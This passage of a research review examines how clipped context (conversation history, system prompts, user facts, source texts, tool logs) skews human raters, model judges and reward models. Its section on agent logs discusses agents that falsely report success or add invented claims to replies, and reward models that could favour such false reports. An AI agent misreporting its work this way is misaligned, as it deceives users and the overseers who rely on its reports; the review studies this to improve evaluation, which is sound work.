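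Raters who saw none of the conversation rated more replies as relevant, and more as useful, than raters who saw some of it. The researchers attribute this to the raters having no grounds for rejecting a reply. If a user asks for "something else like that", a rater who can't see what "that" was will tend to assume that the recommended film fits.

Many individual labels changed as well. On relevance, the final labels from raters with no history matched those from raters with the full history for 60.98 percent of replies, compared with about 50 percent if labels were assigned by coin toss. A rough calculation from how often individual raters agreed, assuming independent mistakes, suggests that two groups of three raters who read the same text would match on about nine replies in ten. Most of the mismatch therefore probably comes from the missing history.

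The usefulness labels matched for only 14.63 percent of replies, or about 6 of the 40. Choosing among three levels at random would produce matches about 33 percent of the time, so the ratings must have shifted systematically. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because three raters can pick three different levels, leaving no majority.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by how well raters agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

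κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is one half, a kappa of 0.53 means raters agree on about 77 percent of items, and 0.70 means they agree on about 85 percent. The table shows the average kappa in each of the study's six conditions. In the last three, raters saw the latest exchange plus a short text in place of the history.

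| Earlier context shown to raters | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's need, as stated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Raters agreed more on relevance when they saw more history, but kappa can reveal missing context only when raters fill the gap in different ways. They did so in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), where workers labelled the unstated link between two passages, such as cause or sequence in time, with only one or two sentences of surrounding text. Some of their disagreement arose because each worker imagined a different wider context. In the tenant's case, however, everyone who reads the clipped conversation will imagine the same ordinary wall and agree on the wrong reply.

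The usefulness ratings show the same problem in real data. Raters who saw no history agreed with one another slightly more than raters who saw the full history (kappa of 0.64 against 0.56), yet the two groups' final labels matched on only 14.63 percent of replies. If each reply has one correct label, at least one group was wrong on each of the other 85 percent. Kappa doesn't show which group was wrong, and Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users to check the labels against.

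Usefulness ratings differed from relevance ratings because raters judging usefulness also saw the user's next message. That message shows the user's direct reaction to the reply, which helps explain why agreement was fairly high even without history. A longer history could conflict with that reaction. In some conversations, the recommender suggested a film the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user answered that they planned to watch it. Raters with the full history had to decide whether the repetition or the user's acceptance mattered more, and they disagreed.

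### A summary or the first request

Siro and colleagues also tested whether a short text could replace the conversation history. GPT-4 wrote either a summary less than half as long as the conversation or a single statement beginning "the user wants". As an alternative to GPT-4, a simple program searched the user's opening messages for phrases such as "looking for" or "recommend me" and copied the first message that made a request.

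The copied request produced the highest agreement on both scales. On relevance, agreement was 0.75 with the copied request, 0.70 with the full history and 0.60 with the summary. GPT-4's statement of the user's need produced slightly lower agreement than no context. The researchers had checked the generated texts and regenerated 15 summaries that left out too many of the films in the conversation. Raters still complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions, and the researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes misrepresented the order of events.

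This evidence for copying the first request is weaker than it appears. With 40 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a difference of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The measure is again agreement, and the researchers warn that raters who saw the first request may have agreed on labels that were not the most accurate.

ReDial also suits the method, since its users tend to keep one preference throughout. One of the study's sample summaries describes a user who wants a dramatic love story, has already seen *The Notebook* and *Titanic*, and would like something new. Raters who saw only the request for a love story would probably agree that *Titanic* was a good suggestion, while raters who read the summary would know the user had already seen it.

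### The user's next message

A user's reaction to a reply is also context, although it comes after the reply. To study its effect, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had 84 workers rate 100 exchanges from ReDial on a scale from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the user's request and the reply, and others also saw the user's next message.

When raters could see the user's next message, the median usefulness rating fell from 70 to 56. They could learn from it that the user had already seen the film or disliked the lead actor. Raters who couldn't see it gave usefulness scores similar to their relevance scores. The median relevance rating fell less, from 71 to 65, and ratings of how interesting the reply was rose, so seeing the message didn't make raters harsher about everything.

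The study also compared the workers' ratings with two experts' judgments of how satisfied the user was. When workers could read the next message, their usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with the experts' judgments (0.66, up from 0.55), although the workers agreed with each other slightly less (kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.56). The experts were not the users, so their judgments are only a better-informed estimate of user satisfaction.

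*Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) found the same leniency in expert raters. Four of the researchers rated replies in 30 exchanges from each of four datasets, including calls to a bus information service and ordinary human conversations. They scored each reply from 1 to 5, with and without the next message. Compared with the scores they gave when they saw the next message, their scores without it were too high in 35.0 percent of cases and too low in 18.6 percent. Unlike the film raters, they agreed with one another more when they had the extra context, and this was true on all four datasets.

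The next message can also be misleading. In one of their examples, a speaker asks how hard a climb will be, gets a clear answer, and then asks what the other person did last week. The researchers lowered the answer's score from 5 to 3 because the speaker seemed uninterested. But people also change the subject after good answers, so treating every change of subject as dissatisfaction would make the earlier scores look more lenient than they were.

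Language models that act as judges have a similar difficulty. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which a user pointed out a problem with a reply. A model revised each reply twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. They kept the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge that saw the original request and both revisions, but not the complaint, picked the successful revision in 34 percent of cases when a large model wrote the revisions and 54 percent when a small one did.

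Those percentages depend on another model's decisions about which revisions had fixed the problem. On real conversations, those decisions agreed poorly with human checks (kappa 0.24). On artificial errors, where agreement was good (kappa 0.81), the judge did better, choosing correctly in 54.6 and 80.9 percent of cases.

### Translation: single sentences and whole documents

The film studies asked for ratings of single replies, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), a well-known study of machine translation, used comparisons. Earlier that year, Microsoft researchers had reported that their Chinese–English system matched professional translators on news articles, based on ratings of isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues gave the same translations to professional translators, who compared the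 human and machine versions either one sentence at a time or as whole articles of about eight sentences.

When raters compared single sentences for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese text, they chose the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, a difference small enough to be chance. When they compared whole articles, they chose the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times. Counting ties, the machine's share fell from 50 to 37 percent. A separate group, which judged only the quality of the English, preferred the human translation even when comparing single sentences. The machine's share in that group fell from 32 percent with single sentences to 22 percent with whole articles.

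Many of the machine translation errors could not be seen in a single sentence. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, where the machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in its own sentence, but together they leave the reader unsure how many apps the article is about.

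Part of the change could arise because a whole article contains more evidence than a sentence, so a small, steady advantage for the human translator would be easier to notice even if no error depended on context. That would fit the ratings of English quality better than those of accuracy, where raters who saw single sentences slightly preferred the machine. The experiment had only four raters for accuracy and four for English, and their agreement was low, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32. Läubli and colleagues also assumed that the human translations were better, which the examples support but the votes alone can't prove.

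### Toxicity: rare changes in rare labels

In other tasks, context rarely changes a label. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group read each comment alone, while a separate group also read the discussion's title and the previous comment. The final label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. With context, nine labels changed to toxic and four changed to non-toxic.

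The study gives "Great argument!" as an example of a comment that is hard to judge alone. The comment before it called someone "inherently stupid", so the reply may be endorsing the insult or responding to it sarcastically.

The share of labels that changed, 5.2 percent, understates the effect because toxic comments are rare. The group that saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group that didn't see it missed nine of them, more than half.

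Nine changes in one direction and four in the other could be chance, but a larger sample shows a difference in the same direction. Raters labelled 59 of 10,000 comments toxic when they read them alone, and 151 of 10,000 other comments toxic when they read them with context. The design may have exaggerated the difference. In early trials, workers who received more of the preceding discussion tended to ignore it, so the researchers made them answer an extra question about whether the previous comment was more or less toxic. That question may have made this group more alert to toxicity, apart from what the context itself revealed.

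Rare changes are also hard to detect in average test scores. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers with and without the previous comment and found no benefit from including it. In a follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), the group attributed this to the small number of comments whose toxicity depends on context, which have little effect on the average. Their remedy was to build datasets with more of these comments. A reward model's average accuracy could likewise stay the same when a developer clips its input, even if the model now misjudges the reply in nearly every conversation like the tenant's.

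Other work agrees that context changes how people perceive toxicity, but *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) notes that the few earlier controlled experiments differed on the type and extent of the effect. Raters sometimes notice that context is missing. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people who labelled sentences for hostility to autistic people reported that more than half of the ones they found difficult needed more context. An "I can't tell from this" option would catch those cases, but not the ones where the remaining text looks complete.

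### Adding context that was never there

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took bare questions from five existing sets used for comparing chatbots and added details about the person asking, rather than removing text. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. Language models wrote the added context as follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes".

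The researchers compared three pairs of chatbots under three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the raters had the added context. In the second, raters had the context but judged the same replies. In the third, the chatbots had also used the context to write their replies. Human raters judged 100 questions per pair, with three people for each judgement, and language models judged all 1,881. The table shows the first-named chatbot's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means it lost.

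| Pair and rater | No context | Raters only | Raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash, humans | −8.5 | −9.7 | +19.8 |
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash, models | −13.9 | +7.7 | +36.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B, humans | +21.3 | +9.4 | +31.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B, models | +0.3 | −9.7 | +50.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large, humans | −15.3 | −13.3 | +15.0 |
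| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large, models | +16.0 | −6.3 | +28.0 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse which chatbot wins. When only the judges, human or model, received the context, the human raters' winner stayed the same in all three pairs. The model judges' winner changed in all three, though one pair had been nearly tied without the context. The human raters' winner changed in two pairs when the chatbots also used the context to write new replies. Those reversals may have happened because GPT-4o and Gemma were better at adapting to a user, not because raters changed their minds about the same text.

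Individual human judgements can change even when the totals stay stable. If context makes 15 people switch to GPT-4o and 15 others switch to Gemini, 30 verdicts have changed but the score is the same. The totals are also imprecise because they are based on small counts. In the first human comparison, Gemini led by about 40 questions to 33.

Agreement between raters rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points when they saw the context, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. When explaining their choices, raters with context referred less often to surface qualities such as style, tone or length. The rating form may account for some of this, because raters with context had to check each reply against every stated detail before choosing, which focuses attention on content.

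### How often the earlier conversation matters

These studies give very different rates of change because the tasks depend on context to different degrees. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) estimates how often context matters in ordinary chatbot use. A model answered the last message in each of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier messages, and a judge model decided whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. When the sample was weighted to represent the roughly 1,900 conversations it came from, the answers differed that much in 44.7 percent of conversations (95 percent confidence interval, 33.8 to 56.1).

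The rate was 68.5 percent in conversations from a commercial source and 35.4 percent in PRISM, a public research dataset. With a summary of at most 160 words, written without knowledge of the last message, the overall rate fell to 30.8 percent and average answer quality rose almost to its level with the full conversation. The summaries therefore usually contained enough for a good answer, though often a different one.

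Tannenbaum drew only one answer per condition, so there is no comparison between two answers that both used the full conversation. A model can give different recommendations for the same input, so part of the 44.7 percent, and perhaps much of the 30.8 percent, could be ordinary variation. The figures also describe what a model writes, and a rater could still prefer the same reply in a pair even when the missing messages would have led to a different answer.

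### From lenient ratings to wrong preferences

Raters who lacked context were usually too generous. They accepted more film recommendations, overrated more replies in the bus and conversation data, and missed toxic comments. When raters compare two replies, being equally generous to both does no harm, because they still pick the better one.

Hiding context may help some texts more than others. In the translation study, hiding the rest of the article concealed inconsistencies in the machine translation, but the human translation had few of them. When raters see only part of a chatbot conversation, the replies that gain most are likely to be those that contradict an earlier message, repeat a rejected suggestion or break a rule the user set at the start. Training a reward model on such ratings would then teach it to tolerate those faults. Missing context can also make text look worse, as with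 the four Wikipedia comments that looked toxic only on their own. Similarly, a short answer may look lazy to a rater who didn't see the user's earlier request for brevity.

Developers who build preference pairs from separate ratings can introduce a further error if the raters saw different amounts of the conversation. A reply rated by someone who saw only the last message has an advantage, unrelated to its quality, over one rated by someone who read everything. Siro and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing systems across datasets whose raters saw different amounts of conversation.

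Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree won't remove these errors, and could make them a larger share of the data. When the clipped text makes the wrong reply look clearly better, as it does for the tenant, raters will all choose that reply and the pair will be kept. A developer can check for these errors by showing new raters the complete conversation for a sample of the kept pairs and counting how many labels change. A second group can rate the same sample from the clipped text, to measure how many labels change through ordinary disagreement.

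None of these experiments measured how often clipping reverses people's preference between two chatbot replies in a conversation of thousands of words. The film conversations are about 150 words long, and the Wikipedia raters saw one earlier comment. Forty or even 250 examples are also too few to measure a rare effect precisely. If the true rate were 5 percent, a developer would need about 1,800 pairs to estimate it to within one percentage point.

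## What happens when instructions, user details, sources or tool results are left out?

Researchers can test model judges the way Siro and colleagues tested human raters, by having each judge score the same reply with and without part of the context. Many benchmarks instead give the judge the full context every time and count its mistakes. This measures how well the judge uses the context, but not how its scores change when part of it is missing.

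### System prompts and earlier rules

A teacher using a chatbot with a class tells it to give hints, never answers. Ten turns later, the class asks why ice floats. One reply explains that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. The other asks the class what happens to a full bottle of water in the freezer. A judge that has only the question would rate the explanation higher, although the hint is the better reply because it follows the teacher's rule.

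Pitis and colleagues used Multifaceted Bench to measure the effect of removing a system prompt. In this dataset, the same request appears under several system prompts, each with its own reply. The researchers tested nine models on 918 comparisons, each between a reply written for the stated system prompt and one written for a different system prompt. Without the system prompt, the models chose correctly between 50 and 57 percent of the time. With it, GPT-4 Turbo reached 64.0 percent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct reached 68.7 percent, both well below the researchers' own context-aware model.

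As with RPR, the scores near 50 percent follow from the design, so they don't show how often a real system prompt decides between two replies. The scores with the system prompt are more informative: GPT-4 Turbo gained only 14 of a possible 50 points when the prompt was included. The dataset may explain some of the shortfall, because its creators hadn't designed it for such comparisons and a reply written for one system prompt may also suit another.

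More recent benchmarks test whether judges apply rules from earlier turns, but they don't remove those rules. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 22 judges on 842 instructions, of which 202 are conversations with rules carried over from earlier turns and 247 test obedience to a system prompt. For each instruction, a single language model wrote several replies, and annotators or checking programs recorded which rules each reply obeyed. One reply counts as better than another only if it obeys every rule the other obeys and at least one more. The judges rank the replies and are scored by Kendall's correlation, which, if there are no ties, equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

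Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, which means it put roughly 80 percent of pairs in the right order. People scored 0.755, or roughly 88 percent. No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2, or about 60 percent, although specialised models had performed about as well as general ones on *RewardBench 2*.

These results don't clearly show that models lose track of rules from earlier turns. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.639 on single-turn instructions and 0.570 on conversations, but people's scores fell by about the same amount, from 0.789 to 0.714. The conversations also average only about three turns, so they provide little evidence of how models handle a rule from ten turns back.

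Wen and colleagues found that judges did better when they checked each rule on a list than when they compared whole replies. A list puts the earlier rules next to the reply, so the judge doesn't have to find them in the conversation. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long-lasting rules, the judge also checks rules separately, deciding at every turn whether the reply obeys each one still in force. The method proved reliable in tests of four candidate judges, which recognised violations more easily than obedience.

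Wen and colleagues found instead that the main weakness was missed violations. The difference probably comes from how the test replies were produced. For *SEQUOR*, the researchers told a model to break the rule, which tends to produce obvious violations. The replies in *IF-RewardBench* come from models that had not been told to break rules, so their violations are more likely to be minor.

*ComplexIF* (2026) introduces rules at different turns and attributes the difficulty of its tasks to the number of rules, not the length of the conversation. If this finding about the models that write replies holds in ordinary use, those models will break rules most often in conversations where many rules have accumulated. A judge that sees only the last few messages of such a conversation would lack most of those rules.

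### Facts about the user

Suppose someone asks for a plan to lose five kilos before a wedding. One reply gives a daily calorie target and a sample menu. The other declines to set a target and suggests planning meals with a doctor or dietitian. Many people would find the first reply more useful, but it could seriously harm a user who mentioned earlier that they are recovering from anorexia.

The most direct evidence on removing such facts comes from Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro six questions on each of eight health and personal finance themes, such as managing debt. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, chronic illness and little support from others. OpenAI's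 o3 then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

Without a profile, the replies averaged about 5, which the scale defines as safe. With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same replies averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern held for all three chatbots.

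Kempermann and colleagues removed context from the judge, but they scored replies one at a time. The order of two replies reverses only when the profile lowers one reply's score much more than the other's, as the history of anorexia does. The size of the drop also depends on o3 and its instructions, which the researchers refined by hand but didn't check against expert ratings at scale. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in the exact scores.

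A complete transcript wouldn't always solve this problem, because users leave out important facts. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question before the chatbots answered. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safe advice or ordinary users' rankings of what they would be likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the profile.

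Many questions in test data leave out relevant facts. Three models agreed that 53 percent of the 3,580 questions Malaviya and colleagues examined needed more context. When a question leaves out who is asking, the answer suits some people better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers as most relevant for people from Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. However, its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's ratings (coefficients from 0.28 to 0.65).

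Facts about the user can also make a dangerous-looking request acceptable. A question about fatal drug doses may come from a hospital pharmacist writing a safety poster, in which case a refusal is the worse reply. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 risky-looking requests with one context that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the released data. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, far more than the three or so raters in many studies.

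Context had a large and statistically significant effect on people's safety judgments. The language models' judgments differed noticeably from people's, especially for commercial models in the safe contexts. The seven model judges in the released data all had the context, so missing text doesn't explain their disagreements with people. A judge that rejects the pharmacist's question despite a full explanation would make the same mistake without it.

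*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) also found that current models fail to adapt their safety standards to the user. But it mainly tests the models that write replies, and assumes they already have the user's profile.

How much a missing explanation hurts a judge's accuracy depends partly on what the judge learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 judges classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, with and without a note explaining unfamiliar terms. One set had 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which were unlikely to be in most of the judges' training data. On this set, the notes raised the judges' average F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10 percent. The notes gave no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean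 and Japanese, even though many of these prompts needed local knowledge. The researchers think most judges had already learned the terms.

The small average benefit from explaining terms is a poor estimate of the harm from leaving out personal facts, because a judge can learn slang from its training data but not one user's diagnosis. Alloula and colleagues also changed the safety policy in the prompt and found that most judges still gave their usual verdicts. Leaving out an unusual policy might change little for those judges, because they weren't following it anyway.

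### Source documents

An employee gives a chatbot the staff handbook and asks how many days of paid leave people get for moving house. One reply says staff get two days if they give a fortnight's notice. The other says the handbook covers annual, sick and parental leave but doesn't mention moving. The second reply is better because the handbook has no rule about moving. Without the handbook, the first looks like a direct answer and the second like a failure to find one.

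Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on choices of this kind. It has 2,000 pairs of replies, most of them answers to questions about a supplied text and the rest summaries of one. The researchers apply their criteria in a fixed order, because a reply can be better in one respect and worse in another:

1. If one reply answers and the other declines, the answer wins when the source contains the necessary information, and the refusal wins when it doesn't.
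2. If both replies give an answer, the one that stays faithful to the source wins.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the shorter one without unnecessary material wins.

A brief, accurate answer therefore ranks above a thorough one with an invented deadline. Xu and colleagues created pairs of replies from existing human ratings where they could. For other pairs, they had a language model write refusals, add false statements, remove relevant points or insert needless quotations. They kept the two replies in each pair similar in length, except in the conciseness tests.

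Each judge saw every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table gives the results for five of the 20 judges, in percent.

| Judge | Source has the answer | Source lacks the answer | Faithfulness, questions | Conciseness, questions | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
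| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 15.3 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 20.4 | 51.9 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 12.9 | 45.8 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 | 21.6 | 39.6 |

All five models did worse when the correct choice was the reply admitting that the source lacked the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, chose correctly in 43.2 percent of these pairs, while the four specialised judges of the same size did so in 11.2 to 26.4 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges favour replies with concrete content, and that training a model to be a judge may strengthen this tendency.

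The judges sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether the correct criterion had decided each verdict. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average when a right verdict counted only if the correct criterion had decided it. Telling judges which single criterion to apply, instead of giving them the full order of criteria, helped only a little.

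The judges always had the source text, so ContextualJudgeBench doesn't measure the effect of removing it. A judge that always preferred the reply with an answer would score 100 percent when the source has the answer and 0 when it doesn't. Skywork-70B comes fairly close, with 82.4 and 11.2 percent, so removing the source might change few of its choices between an answer and a refusal. o1 is much better at recognising unanswerable questions and depends on the source to do so, so its choices might change more.

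All the judges were generative models because Xu and colleagues knew of no scalar reward model trained for this kind of task. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) cites a later project, RAGferee, that trains reward models to favour appropriate refusals and answers grounded in the source.

### Tool results and agent histories

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, and its log records the calls and their results. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and the clinic's booking system rejects the change. One possible reply confirms the appointment for Thursday. Another reports that the change failed and that the appointment is still on Tuesday. The second reply is better because it is true. Without the log, a reward model can't tell which reply is true and has to compare an apparent success with an admitted failure.

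Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much worse judges perform without the log. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handles refund requests correctly, and a program then inserts a single error into a copy of the run. Mohammadi tested judges on 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of error. Four of these types leave the final reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the order qualifies.

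The judge was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. With only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these four errors, depending on the error. This looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

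Δ was zero for all four errors, as expected when the judge's input is identical for the faulty and correct runs. When the same model had the whole log and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 runs with these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

That judge had both a different instruction and more text, so Mohammadi then varied the two separately. The table shows Δ for the four errors that leave the reply unchanged.

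| What the judge receives | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

None of the instructions compensated for the missing log. When the judge had the log but was given the narrower instruction, it still caught every refund made without the check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy.

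Having the log didn't make the judge check the reply against it. In another type of faulty run, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim that it also cancelled a subscription, when no subscription appears in the log. For this error, Δ was 0.18 with the log and 0.16 without it. The judge flagged one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

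If a reward model receives only the final reply, two runs that end with the same message get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the run that made a check over the one that skipped it. When one agent falsely claims success and another admits failure, the false claim can even get the higher reward.

Mohammadi also tested the judges on real errors, which are less clean than inserted ones. Qwen 2.5 ran the support desk 60 times, and an automatic checker found 13 failed runs. The judge given only the reply flagged 11 of these, while the judge given the full log flagged 6. However, the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed, compared with 4 for the full-log judge. In the seven failures that the full-log judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, then stopped and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. Thirteen failures are too few to rank the judges,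 but the log clearly helped less here than with the inserted errors.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on more varied tasks. They collected 1,302 runs in which agents used websites, for example to shop or manage IT requests, and experts recorded whether each run succeeded. The main measure is precision, the share of the runs accepted by a judge that experts also considered successful. None of the 12 judges reached 70 percent, so more than 30 percent of the runs each judge accepted were failures. A developer who used these verdicts to choose training examples would train the agent on those failures.

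Some mistakes occurred because the judge couldn't see the page. One agent was told to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened the second product in the first row. It reported that it had found the right product, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent added the cereal to the cart and reported only that it had found the cereal, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. Giving the judge a longer input wouldn't have prevented this error, because the agent's message never claimed a purchase.

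*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods of judging an agent's run. Some give the judge the full sequence of steps, while one gives it only the final screen, as a screenshot with a structured text description of its elements. The methods also use different prompts, so a difference in accuracy between them doesn't isolate the effect of the missing steps. Even a complete log may omit something the agent never looked at. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the environment themselves, and also includes an ordinary judge that receives only the instruction and the record of the run.

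### When extra context makes judgments worse

Lù and colleagues also varied how much of the final web page a GPT-4o mini judge received. It always had the agent's actions and written reasoning, and it could also receive a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, or both. The judge had to decide whether the agent had succeeded and whether the agent had got stuck repeating the same actions. The table gives precision and recall in percent. Recall is the share of successful or repetitive runs that the judge identified.

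| View of the final page | Success, precision | Success, recall | Repetition, precision | Repetition, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 |
| Outline | 61.5 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 92.5 | 16.8 |

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information can distract a judge, because the judge's precision on success fell when it was given the outline as well as the screenshot. But precision fell by only 2.4 points and recall rose by 3.4, so this result is weak evidence of harm.

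The repetition results support their conclusion better. The judge found 59.1 percent of the repetitive runs with no view of the page, but only 16.8 percent with both views. It could have recognised the repetition from the list of actions, which it had every time. Its precision rose with both views, so seeing the page may have made it more cautious as well as less attentive to the actions.

Extra context lowered accuracy less in ordinary chatbot comparisons. Pitis and colleagues added a short description of what mattered in each part of RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. Accuracy fell from 77.8 to 75.5 percent for Prometheus-2, a model trained to judge by stated criteria, and barely changed for GPT-4 Turbo. It rose from 83.8 to 87.1 percent for the researchers' context-aware model, so the descriptions contained useful information.

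Context can also make model judges less likely than people to declare a tie. When Malaviya and colleagues gave their model judges invented details about the user, ties between the same replies fell from 5.6–7.9 percent to under 0.6 percent across all three chatbot pairs. Human raters who received the details declared more ties in two of the three pairs, and 17.6 percent in one of them. The researchers think the models check each stated detail and magnify small differences in how well the replies meet it. In preference data, this would turn some near-ties into labels favoring one reply.

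Irrelevant text doesn't always make judges less accurate. When Alloula and colleagues attached explanations written for other prompts, the judges' accuracy hardly changed. Those explanations only covered unrelated terms, so the judges could easily disregard them. Text about the judgment itself can be harder to disregard. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues told judges how their verdicts would affect the future operation of the model under evaluation. This changed their assessments across a set of 1,520 replies whose text stayed the same.

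## Do reward models use the context they are given?

A reward model can receive a whole conversation and still score a reply mostly on features of the reply itself. The usual training loss does little to prevent this.

### Why training allows neglect

Suppose a dataset contained the two mirror replies twice. In one copy the tenant has mentioned the lease, and the leaning mirror wins. In the other there is no lease, and drilling wins. A model that looked only at the replies would produce the same reward gap g both times, so its average loss on the two copies would be

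½ [−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)]

This loss is smallest at g = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Only a model that used the lease message could get below that. But if the dataset contains the pair just once, a model given only the replies can bring the loss on it arbitrarily close to zero.

In real datasets, the same pair of replies almost never appears under two prompts. This is because possible replies far outnumber the examples in any dataset, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. The loss can therefore fall even if the model receives no prompts.

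Both replies in a pair are also usually on topic, because a language model wrote them for the same prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, argue that ordinary training therefore never contrasts a reply that fits the prompt with a fluent reply to a different one. A reward model may be able to pick the winner from length, bold type or a stock opening phrase alone. If the longer reply wins 80 percent of the comparisons, a model can reach 80 percent accuracy by always picking the longer one. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained on, the chosen reply was longer about 60 percent of the time.

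They also give a formal version of the problem. Let S measure how much better one reply meets the request than the other, and let A measure a difference unrelated to the request, such as length. Suppose the probability of the label is σ(aS + bA). If S and A always rise and fall together in the data, say with A = S, then aS + bA = (a + b)S, and the labels determine only the sum a + b. A model with all its weight on length then fits exactly as well as one with all its weight on the request, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

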